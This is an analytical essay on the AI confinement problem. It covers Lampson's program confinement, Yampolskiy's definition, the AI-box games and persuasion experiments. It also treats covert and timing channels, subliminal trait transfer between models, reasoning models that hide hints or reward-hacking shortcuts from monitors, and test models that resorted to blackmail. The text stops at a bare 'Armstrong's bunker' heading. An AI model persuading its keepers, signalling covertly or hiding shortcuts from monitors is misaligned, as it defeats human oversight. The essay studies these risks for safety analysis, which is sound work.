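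Some channels out of the program have to stay open. The owner of the tax program needs a copy of the bill, for instance, and the program could encode part of the customer's accounts in the amount. Lampson proposed *masking*, which lets the customer determine what goes into such a channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can refuse the job if the sum is wrong. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd at first, but pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way. Under *enforcement*, the supervisor makes the program's visible effects on the machine match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, and a customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer to limit its size instead.

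Lampson argued only that a solution to the confinement problem was plausible. According to Crowell and colleagues, many studies had shown by 2013 that the problem was far from solved. The programs involved were not intelligent.

### Yampolskiy's definition, clause by clause

Yampolskiy adopted Lampson's problem and much of its vocabulary. In his Thessaloniki paper, he defined the *AI confinement problem* as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to a confined environment. The entity must be unable to exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from the "confinement authority". An AI that violates this protocol has *escaped*.

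The definition applies confinement to an *entity*, whereas Lampson applied it to a program while it runs. The definition also doesn't mention memory. Researchers who consult an AI for months would probably want it to remember earlier conversations, which Lampson's first condition rules out.

The word *exchange* covers information going in as well as out. Lampson's customer gave the service whatever data it needed and worried only about information getting out. For an AI, what goes in matters too, because the system could use what it learns about its keepers. *Legitimate or covert channels* is Lampson's distinction between paths meant to carry information, like the bill, and paths that carry it by accident, like the program's effect on the machine's speed.

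The *confinement authority* has no counterpart in Lampson's paper. His customer decides what may happen to their own data, while the authority gives permission on behalf of everyone outside. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't say who the authority is. It could be a government committee, the head of a laboratory or the researcher at the keyboard, and these would be very different security arrangements.

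On this definition, a single bit of unauthorised communication counts as an escape, even if it is harmless and nobody notices it. But the definition doesn't cover the outcome that people fear most, in which an AI persuades the authority to connect it to the internet, because the authority has then authorised the connection.

Discounting any permission that the AI influenced would rule out too much, since people want an adviser to influence them. If researchers never changed their minds after reading an AI's answers, they would have no reason to ask it anything. The definition would need to separate permission won by good reasons from permission won by manipulation. Inspecting the channel can't do this, because the two may use the same number of words, or even the same words. A more practical repair would ensure that whoever can authorise a release never reads what the AI writes, much as companies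 require a second person to approve the payroll clerk's payments. This helps, but the reader still has to report to the person who authorises releases, and a reader whom the AI has persuaded will argue its case in the report.

### The customer becomes the person at risk

In Lampson's confinement problem, a customer uses a program that might leak the customer's secrets to the program's owner. Confinement prevents this by letting the program send output only to the customer, which is safe because the secrets are already the customer's own. In the AI version, confinement protects the outside world from the program itself. The caller still receives the output, and is therefore the person most exposed to the program.

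A leak in Lampson's sense needs a recipient who knows where to look, such as a program's owner who can decode information hidden in a customer's bill. A newly built AI may have no such accomplice, which would make it easier to confine in this respect. But it does have a reader who has been told to pay attention and who wants the answers to be useful.

A program can satisfy every one of Lampson's conditions and still harm its customer. Suppose the tax program also gives investment advice and recommends shares in its owner's company. If the customer buys them, the owner makes money without learning anything from the accounts, even though the confinement has worked. Lampson would have classed this as a service that doesn't perform as advertised, an injury he set aside. The AI papers had therefore borrowed a solution to the problem of leaks, but they still needed one for this second problem.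 Lampson's reason for setting it aside doesn't apply to them, because a customer can take bad tax figures to court, but after a disaster on the scale these authors feared there might be nobody to compensate.

Masking works no better. A customer can calculate a bill in advance, but people consult a superintelligence for answers they can't calculate. Yampolskiy's proposal to ask only "safe questions", which people could eventually have answered for themselves, can be read as an attempt to regain some of this control. Limiting the amount of information doesn't guarantee safety. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a bound on how much strategic agents can leak need not bound the harm they can do.

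Lampson's transitivity rule applies well to the human reader. If the reader counts as something the AI can call on, then the reader must be either trusted or confined. Trusting the reader, in Lampson's sense, would mean believing that they will never help the AI get anything out. Software engineers can at least try to verify this for a supervisor program, because its code stays the same while it runs, but persuasion can change a person's intentions during a conversation. Confining the reader would mean taking away their power to act on the answers, and someone else would then have to decide what to do with them.

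Yampolskiy could not avoid this by isolating the AI completely, since *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* was meant to let humanity benefit from a superintelligence, and any benefit has to reach a human being. This dependence is especially clear with an Oracle AI, which has effects only through its readers. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. If the hardware is secure, the people who consult the AI are the weakest element left, and Armstrong's earlier warning about social engineering applies to them.

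Later papers explicitly treated manipulation of humans as a containment risk. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) observed that some natural goals would give an AGI an incentive to convince its developers and operators to do dangerous things. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) listed social engineering among the threats that containment software should guard against, separately from information leakage and from cyberattacks launched inside the container. Listing it separately improved on the original definition, but software can do less about social engineering than about the other threats, because a program that can count the bits in a message still can't tell whether the message will mislead a researcher.

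*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay that builds on work by the American research organisation RAND, describes people as *side channels*. In security, a side channel is an accidental route through which a system leaks information, such as the time a calculation takes. The comparison is a useful reminder to include people in the analysis, but it makes the route sound more accidental than it is, because the answers are supposed to reach the reader.

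### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky played the part of an AI to try to settle an argument about how easily one could talk its way out of confinement. His opponents held that a person who had firmly decided to keep an AI confined could keep saying no. Yudkowsky replied that a mind far better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and he proposed a game. Two people would talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the *gatekeeper*, who could release it. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

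Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game and said he had voluntarily followed the rules for the AI in both games.

The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason, even a bad one, and may drop out of character. A single gatekeeper makes the decision alone and can't consult friends during the game. The AI player supplies the results of any tests the gatekeeper runs on the AI within the story. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything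 but the outcome unless both agree.

Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI than real life would be. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous design from the AI hasn't lost, even though the design gives the AI an obvious way to escape, so the sale in the earlier investment example wouldn't count as a win for the AI. Other rules help the AI, since a real gatekeeper could walk away, ask a colleague or run a test whose result the AI doesn't control. Yudkowsky said openly that the game wasn't meant to be fair, because its purpose was to settle a specific dispute about whether a determined person could be persuaded.

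Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The sample wasn't random, because his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, although he had doubts about how sincerely the later players believed this.

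Yudkowsky's choice of resolute gatekeepers suited his purpose, because one real counterexample refutes the claim that no words could ever move such a person. But it is hard to tell whether the counterexample is real. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics couldn't read them and decide that they would have resisted, but this also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. The argument might have worked on a real gatekeeper, or it might have worked only because this was a game. Nobody was going to be hurt by the release, and the gatekeeper gave up $10 or $20. A player who already worried about AI could decide, for example, that a win for the AI would be a useful warning to others.

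Yampolskiy considered the experiments unscientific and thought they were designed to show that confinement was impossible. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His page also records Hal Finney's suggestion that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and publish that exchange. Readers would then know how committed the gatekeeper had been, and the game itself could stay secret.

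### Replications, mostly by volunteers

Other people have since played the game with mixed results. In September 2013 a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, reported losing two games as the AI. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. The first game ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. Its gatekeeper, Alexei, had negotiated a change that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imagined world. The second game, against an anonymous gatekeeper, ran for five hours and about 17,000 words. Alexei read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. An update put Tuxedage's overall record at three wins and three losses.

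The players' forecasts are more informative than the score. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1%. Tuxedage's own forecasts were 90%, made before the rule change, and 85%. If both of those had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been 1.5%, so Tuxedage was probably overconfident. But the gatekeepers thought they had been overconfident too, even though they won. Both said they came close to letting the AI out, and afterwards they put Tuxedage's chance against an average person at 80% and 90%. Alexei concluded that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. This lesson is probably the best thing to come out of the games, and it holds whatever the true success rate is.

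Later reports don't narrow the estimate of that rate much. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the two players lived together and hadn't registered the game in advance, although the gatekeeper had told some friends about it. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* is by an AI player who devised a new strategy and lost. People choose whether to play and whether to write about it, so a tally of the published wins and losses would have no clear meaning.

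### Controlled studies of persuasion

By 2025 researchers could test real AI systems on thousands of participants and compare the results with a control group. The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with the control group, the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1.

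These figures are average movements along a scale, so 11.8 doesn't mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. The effects also faded, with participants retaining between 36% and 42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in dialogue than in a 200-word written message, which is a reason to worry more about an AI that chats with its keeper than about one that submits a report.

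Across all models, a tenfold increase in computing power used for training was associated with a gain in persuasion of only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Neither result suggests that a more capable system would suddenly be able to control people's minds, although the trend covers language models only up to 2025 and is limited evidence about a superintelligence. Training aimed at persuasion mattered more, raising a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a keeper shouldn't treat feeling convinced as a sign that an answer is true.

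*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the theory promoted rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, than those who heard it debunked.

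Comparing chatbots fairly with human persuaders is harder. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with a human advocate on immigration, but the human appeared in a 30- to 60-second video, so the format differed as well as the speaker. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) made a closer comparison, in which human persuaders with money at stake tried to influence people taking a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were, whether arguing for right or wrong answers, and its advice changed how much the quiz takers earned.

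In that study, people complied less over repeated interactions once the model's unreliability became apparent. Like Lampson's dissatisfied customer, they had the wrong outputs as evidence. This reaction protects people against an adviser that is often wrong about things they can check, but not against a treacherous turn after years of correct answers.

This evidence all concerns beliefs, but a gatekeeper has to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The conversations averaged seven minutes, and the models tried to get participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, it was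 19.7 points higher. Unlike the figures for opinions, these are shares of people.

A chatbot version's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason not to judge a keeper's reliability from opinions alone. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were committed opponents of release, and the petition results suggest that a confined AI would more easily sway someone who already half agreed with it and only needed a push to act.

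Signing a petition is far less consequential than releasing a superintelligence. The participants were paid to take part, gave up little by signing, and had not been trained to expect manipulation. A real gatekeeper would know the stakes and would presumably be harder to persuade. But the studies used short conversations with systems far below superintelligence, and a gatekeeper might spend years on the job. An average effect also doesn't show how easily the most susceptible person in a group can be persuaded, and an AI may need to persuade only that person.

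Even a very reliable keeper will probably give way eventually if the AI keeps trying. Let *p* be the chance that one conversation leads to a dangerous concession. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one concession in *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A keeper who would give way once in a hundred conversations therefore has a 63% chance of doing so at some point in the first hundred. Requiring two such keepers to give way in the same conversation cuts this to about 1%, provided that their lapses are independent too. They might not be, because the same AI would be talking to both, and an argument that convinces one may convince the other. If the two keepers always fell for the same arguments, the chance would return to 63%, so a second keeper helps most when chosen for disagreeing with the first.

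## Covert channels and answers of a few bits

Yampolskiy proposed limiting a confined superintelligence to answers roughly as short as a yes or a no. He wanted to give it fewer chances to manipulate people, since it couldn't argue at length, and to leave no room in its answers for hidden messages. The worry about hidden messages came from a branch of computer security that looks for unintended ways information can leave a program and measures how much each could carry.

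### From Lampson's three classes to storage and timing

Lampson sorted leaks by the route they use. *Storage channels* use anything the supervisor keeps that the confined program can change and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. A file in the owner's directory is an obvious example and a file lock a less obvious one. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The owner's program can then learn whether the confined program is using a file by trying to open it, so the confined program has sent one bit without writing anything. Lampson thought programmers could close storage channels fairly easily once they had found them, in this case by giving the confined program its own copy of the file, but finding them all was harder.

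The tax program's bill is a *legitimate channel*. Lampson estimated that a strict format could cut the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or a few tens of bits, though not to zero. He used the term *covert channels* only for accidental routes, such as a program's effect on the machine's speed.

Later researchers redefined these classes. In 1999 Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reported that specialists now called both storage channels and *timing channels*, which carry information in the timing of events, covert. They treated a message hidden inside permitted content as *information hiding*. Millen joked that nobody could tell storage and timing channels apart. One colleague had called a channel based on the position of a disk's arm a timing channel "with a storage exploitation".

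Millen had been surprised to learn of such channels just after he proved mathematically that an experimental operating system obeyed its access rules. The system's designer explained how a program with secret data could signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota. The rules covered who could read and write which data, but not everything a program might detect.

Kemmerer published a more systematic search method in 1982. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, outlines it. Analysts draw up a table with a row for each shared resource and a column for each basic operation, then mark which operations can read or change which resources. A storage channel exists wherever a program with secret data can make a change that a less privileged program can detect. A timing channel also requires a clock or other time reference that both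 programs can consult.

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy adds the condition that the designers of the confinement did not anticipate the channel, as when an AI uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. This condition is unhelpful, because designers can anticipate a channel and still be unable to close it. According to the Purdue slides, Steven Lipner explained in 1975 that to close every timing channel, designers would have to give each program a private clock that depended only on the program's own activity. But the people using the machine can also tell the time by other means. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels might be impossible wherever programs share physical hardware.

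### Measuring a leak

When designers can't close a channel, they can at least measure its *capacity*, the highest rate at which a sender could reliably get information through it, usually in bits per second. One bit is enough to choose between two possibilities.

In a standard textbook case, a sender has two signals, one lasting 1 millisecond and the other 2, and the receiver can always tell them apart. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *t* milliseconds. Every message ends either in a short signal, which leaves *t* − 1 milliseconds for the rest, or in a long one, which leaves *t* − 2. Therefore

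*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

If a sender has two signals, one lasting one millisecond and the other lasting two, there is 1 possible message that fills one millisecond, 2 that fill two, then 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 for ten. These are the Fibonacci numbers, which eventually grow by a factor of about 1.618 each millisecond. The channel's capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, or about 0.69 bits per millisecond. A sender who used both signals equally often would send only 0.67 bits per millisecond, because each bit would take 1.5 milliseconds on average. To reach capacity, the sender has to make about 62% of the signals short ones.

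Noise lowers a covert channel's capacity but rarely removes it. Lampson pointed out that a program with any effect on the machine, however slight, could use that effect to send information reliably. If a receiver misreads 45% of a sender's binary signals, which is barely better than guessing, each signal can carry only about 0.007 bits, but 10,000 of them could still carry about 70 bits.

Guidelines in the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, classed covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The textbook channel, at 694 bits per second, runs at about seven times the threshold for a high rate.

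Millen explained that the figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed of many computer terminals, which at the time meant teletypes. By 1999 he found it hard to consider that rate high, since designers could hardly avoid some hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second. But he doubted that a slow leak was safe, because a user's most valuable secret might be a 512-bit encryption key. A limit on the rate protects large secrets much better than short ones. At 1 bit per second, a gigabyte of engineering drawings would take about 250 years to leak, but the whole key would leak in under nine minutes.

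### Why one bit can be enough

A message's influence is even less closely tied to its size. Unlike a leaked secret, which does damage because of what it contains, advice does damage through what people do after receiving it, and one bit can decide whether engineers start a reactor. An AI that answered one yes-or-no question a day would send about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per second, far below the rate the Orange Book called acceptable, but its keepers could still do something disastrous on its advice.

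Schroeder de Witt shows that a similar problem arises with secrets when the sender is strategic. Suppose a program handles a customer's financial records, and both the program and its owner know that the most damaging fact is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. An ordinary leaky program has no reason to leak that fact rather than any other part of the records. A strategic program that can leak only one bit can use it to reveal that fact, and if the owner reasons the same way, they don't need to have agreed on a code.

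A limit on capacity therefore supports a conclusion about harm only under certain conditions. Schroeder de Witt names three, any one of which is enough: the sender isn't strategic, the two parties don't share enough knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey that fact. Ordinary capacity limits can still meet the last condition if the harm is spread over many bits of the records, but probably not if it depends on a single diagnosis.

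A keeper who asks an AI a yes-or-no question has already determined what *yes* will mean. The keeper can limit harm more effectively by choosing the options carefully than by shortening the answer. If following either answer would have an acceptable result, a lying AI can do little damage. Yampolskiy's proposal partly reflected this by restricting both the questions and the length of the answers.

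### Safe questions and the two cures

Yampolskiy defined a *safe question* as one that a human could answer without help from the superintelligence. He imagined a scientist with two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are about equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy wrote that a wrong choice would only delay the cure by three years, which implies that exactly one of the two works.

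Yampolskiy gave several reasons for calling this question safe. Each answer is equally likely to be correct. The scientist could find the answer unaided, so Yampolskiy thought the AI's help could only speed up progress and would "in no way change the outcome". The answer also fits in a single bit, which makes it hard to hide anything else in it. A group of trained AI safety engineers would review each question before anyone asked it. Yampolskiy thought they might also need training in computer psychology, a profession he noted did not yet exist.

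The claim that asking can only speed up progress is wrong. If the AI names the right cure, the scientist has it after 3 years, and if it names the wrong one, after 6. Tossing a coin gives an average of 4.5 years. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the expected time is

3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p* years.

The expected wait when following the AI's answer is less than 4.5 years only if *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than one half. An AI that wanted to delay the cure could always name the wrong one, and a scientist who trusted it would wait the full six years. Yampolskiy wanted to confine the AI because it might be hostile, and asking a hostile AI can lengthen the wait.

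The loss is limited, since even the most hostile answer delays the cure by only a year and a half more than a coin toss would on average. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so delaying a general cure by eighteen months could lead to millions of deaths, but this is far from the extinction that Yampolskiy feared from an unconfined superintelligence.

The AI can cause this delay only if the scientist misjudges it. An AI known to lie every time would be as useful as an honest one, because the scientist could do the opposite of what it recommended. If the AI is either perfectly honest or a consistent liar, and the scientist can't tell which, following its advice shortens the expected wait as long as honesty is more likely, which is a much weaker requirement than proof of goodwill.

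Yampolskiy's assumption of equal chances also makes the AI look more useful. A scientist who already had a 70% chance of picking the right cure would wait 3.9 years on average without help, and the AI would shorten that wait only if it were right more than 70% of the time.

However, the proposal looks better with more candidates. Suppose there are sixteen, exactly one works, and the scientist can test only one at a time. Testing them in random order takes 25.5 years on average, and a correct suggestion cuts this to 3 years. A wrong suggestion raises the average only to 27 years, because the scientist wastes one trial before testing the others at random. The suggestion is worth following if the AI is right more than one time in sixteen. With *m* candidates, the threshold is one in *m*, and the AI's answer takes log₂ *m* bits, or four bits for sixteen.

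The scientist should not keep asking, though. If the scientist asks for a new suggestion after every failed trial and always follows it, a hostile AI can leave the real cure until last, making the wait 48 years. Most people would stop trusting it long before that, but an AI trying to keep their trust could mix good advice with bad.

These calculations all assume that a trial reveals whether a cure works. Suppose instead that both candidates cure cancer, but one causes a serious illness twenty years later that no three-year trial would detect. The AI's single bit could then decide whether patients get that illness, not just when they get the cure. Someone has to check the AI's answer before it can do serious damage, but Yampolskiy's definition requires only that a human could find the right answer. It sets no time limit, so a question that people would need a thousand years to answer still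 counts as safe.

### What many short answers add up to

Each extra yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so *n* one-bit answers can distinguish 2ⁿ messages. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 messages, twenty can distinguish more than a million, and thirty-three can distinguish about 8.6 billion, enough to give every living person a different sequence.

An AI can't hide a message in its answers if every question has one correct answer and it always gives that answer, because it has no choice about what to send. To signal to someone outside, it would have to give some wrong answers or wait for questions with more than one acceptable answer. In the two-cures example, a wrong answer would be discovered after three years. The keepers would also have to control when each answer appears. If the AI could choose among 1,000 distinguishable delays, the delay would carry about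 ten bits in addition to the one-bit answer. This would be a timing channel of the kind that Lipner thought so hard to close.

An AI can influence the world without sending a message to anyone outside. Engineers designing a machine might ask it twenty questions, each about a choice between two components that they could have made themselves. If they follow every answer, the AI has chosen one design out of more than a million. Each component may be harmless by itself, but nobody has considered whether the combination is. A review panel would therefore have to examine the questions both individually and as a series, and the finished design would need its own test.

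Good answers can also make people less careful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists simple dependence among the dangers of an AI that only answers questions. A laboratory that has received nineteen correct recommendations will be tempted to shorten or skip the twentieth trial, but the limit on the loss in the two-cures example depends on that trial. It will probably also want longer answers, having seen how useful the short ones were.

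### Traits that pass between networks

Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel even in ordinary software, and trained networks make this harder. A network's behaviour comes from its *weights*, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by programmers. Schroeder de Witt argues that there is generally no complete specification of how a trained agent behaves, so it is impractical to certify that the agent has no hidden way to communicate.

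In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a preference could pass from one network to another through a channel nobody had designed. They instructed a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in the required format and trained a copy of the original model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

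A teacher model could pass on harmful traits in the same way. In another experiment, earlier training had made the teacher misaligned. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes endorsed crime or violence.

The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, and it usually disappeared when they started from different ones. This suggests that the numbers contained no general code for owls that any reader could have learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the result. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change *d* turns the original model into the teacher. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table showing how much each part of the output responds to each weight. One small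 step of training the student to imitate the teacher on that input moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst no further away, whatever the input is about. A student that started from a different model would have a different table, and the argument would fail. The theorem covers only one small step, but the experiments used many, so it makes the owl result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it.

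The experiment partly fits the security definitions. A preference passed through data that wasn't supposed to carry it, and Millen would presumably have called this information hiding, because the researchers had permitted the numbers themselves. But nothing indicates that the teacher was trying to send anything, and the student didn't decode a message, because training on the numbers changed the student directly. Analysts who looked only for a hostile sender would miss this transfer. Kemmerer's method is more useful here because his table records what one program can change and another can detect, whether or not the change is intended as a signal.

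Subliminal learning is a concern mainly for a laboratory that uses a confined AI's output to train other models. Checking the content isn't enough, because a person who reads the numbers sees nothing about owls. Training a student that started from an unrelated model would be a better precaution. The result doesn't show that one-bit answers are unsafe, because the sequences had up to ten numbers of up to three digits, and 10,000 of them could hold as much as a million bits.

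### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Keepers may also miss something that an AI leaves out. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says this text helps safety researchers because they can read how a model arrived at its answer, and then tests how far they can rely on it.

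Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 hints about how to answer test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of these cases and DeepSeek in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. A false justification is worse for a keeper than none, because it can make a bad answer look as if someone has already checked it.

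The 25% figure may understate how informative the written reasoning is. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Google found that training can make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Taking a shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google looked for shortcuts in an existing training run. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of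 the run to 36.4% by the end.

Over the same run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, and those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. A keeper who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

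The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But Google did a similar run after engineers had hidden the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the text caused the decline. According to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training models directly against its monitors so that the models' written reasoning remains useful.

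A covert channel gives someone information that the keepers wanted to hold back. The unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run are not a covert channel, because the keepers failed to get information that they wanted and there is no sign that anyone else received it. Lampson's confinement doesn't address this problem, since a program that writes nothing about its methods can still be perfectly confined.

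The two problems also need different evidence. To show that an AI is signalling, researchers have to find a receiver whose behaviour changes with the hidden content, like the student model that came to prefer owls. To show that a record is incomplete, they have to compare it with something known to have affected the answer, as Anthropic did with its hints. Neither finding proves an intention to deceive. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed steps, partly because of design choices and efforts to save computing power. Some gaps in the record may therefore exist only because the models write less.

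Limiting an AI to short answers makes hidden signalling harder and gives the AI less room to mislead its keepers, but it also gives them less to check. A one-bit answer comes with no reasons. The scientist with two cures doesn't need reasons, because the trial tests the answer directly. Someone who asks an AI whether a new reactor is safe to start has no such test and would need to see the reasoning.

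## Sandboxes, virtual worlds and the price of isolation

Short answers limit what a confined AI can tell people. Early AI safety papers also borrowed the sandbox, the virtual machine and the air gap from ordinary computer security to limit what the AI can do to other computers.

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can use only permitted resources. For example, an operating system can let a downloaded photo-resizing program open one folder of pictures and block access to everything else, including other files and the internet. This protects the rest of the computer, but the program still runs on the main operating system, and a flaw in that system may let the program escape.

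A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer, with its own operating system, that runs on a real one. A program inside it could wreck everything it can access without harming the real computer or any other virtual machine on it. This protection depends on the simulation software. An *air gap* is physical disconnection from networks. It protects machines outside the gap, but a hostile program can still alter or damage the isolated machine.

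### Chalmers's leakproof world

David Chalmers made a more ambitious proposal, to develop AI systems inside a simulated world. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk in which he introduced the idea, lists the four routes he considered to machines more intelligent than people. He thought direct programming and machine learning were hard, and that copying a human brain into software would be difficult to extend further. He thought simulated evolution was the most likely to work, since evolution had already produced human intelligence. Evolution needs an environment, and Chalmers argued that a virtual one, which people would build and monitor, was both the safest and the most plausible choice.

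His 2010 essay gave the safety argument in more detail. A robot shares our physical world, so it can compete with people for space and energy and can hurt them. An AI in a virtual world can't do either directly, however free it is inside that world. People could study it in many environments before deciding whether to give it access to theirs. In the ideal case, the *leakproof singularity*, the laws of the simulated world would let nothing leak out. Machines could design better machines inside the simulation, generation after generation.

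Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless. An AI can't be useful or interesting unless it affects people, who must at least be able to observe it. Observing it lets information out of the simulation, and that information can influence what they do. They will presumably also have kept some way to let the AI out if it turns out well. An AI that knows this can argue for its release by describing the diseases it would cure. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human books could work out how to behave so that its observers would want to release it. Chalmers concluded that people would have to stop information leaking in as well as out. They could not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they would have to leave as few clues as possible that anyone had designed its world.

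The first step of this argument is sound but proves little on its own. Observers might look at a single number, such as how many simulated creatures are alive after a million simulated years. An AI that had no idea anyone was counting could hardly use that number to arrange its release. The danger varies with how much the observers see and how much the AI knows about them. Chalmers accepted this. He thought confinement was almost certainly hopeless against a system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but he expected it to give people at least an initial period to study weaker systems.

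Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, also described the drawbacks of his proposal. Simulating a physical world in detail, with brains in it, would take enormous computing power. It would take less to calculate the surroundings in one process and the inhabitants' decisions in another, as existing virtual worlds often do. But the inhabitants would then find no brains when they examined their bodies, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that minds aren't physical. They would also find it harder to access and improve their own workings. If they were conscious, he thought, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide, so its operators might have to leave it running slowly even if they disliked what they saw.

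Chalmers's favoured route, evolving AI systems, also made confinement more necessary. He warned in the same essay that systems evolved to reproduce are not especially likely to defer to another species. Machine learning produced capable AI before artificial evolution did. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they absorb the information Chalmers wanted to keep from a confined system before anyone tries to confine them.

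Researchers still use simulated worlds, on a smaller scale, to test models. In some of these tests, language models resorted to blackmail inside invented companies, where the emails they sent reached no one. Chalmers's worry about clues applies directly to such tests, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

### Armstrong's bunker

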